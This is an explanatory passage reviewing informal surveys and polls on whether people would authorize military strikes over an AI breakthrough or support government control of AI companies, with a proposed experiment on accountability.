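There seem to be no peer-reviewed experiments on AI strikes or state takeovers yet, only a few informal ones. In *Mikko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mikko describes asking Americans to imagine being president after a Chinese AI breakthrough. In that study of about 40 people, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized a strike on China. If only half the sample read the scenario and they split evenly by politics, that would be nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but its true size is very uncertain.

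*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a similar pilot with 42 people from a LessWrong group on Telegram. About half read a scenario in which the president's advisers unanimously recommended a strike, and 38% of those readers authorized it. That is about eight people out of 21, so the rate among similar readers could plausibly be from 18% to 62%. Both studies used random assignment to test whether a scenario or exercise changed attitudes to international cooperation. Neither randomly varied anything about the strike decision, so they can't show what would make a president more or less likely to attack.

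Evidence on state control comes mostly from ordinary polls. In a survey taken the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, 45% of American adults opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35% supported it, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Support for public ownership was higher in another survey, where 69% backed a public fund that would hold half of AI companies' stock, according to TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors*. That fell to 64% when the question mentioned Bernie Sanders. These answers are relevant to whether voters might punish a leader, but they don't show what a leader would do.

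A better and inexpensive experiment would give everyone the same crisis and tell a randomly chosen half that they will lose office if the strike fails. With 199 people in each half, researchers could detect a fall in support from 20% to 10%, and the February poll alone reached 1,976 adults. This would test accountability directly, but on members of the public who have never run a government or a company. No survey could test selection in the same way, because researchers can't randomly assign people to spend their lives seeking power.
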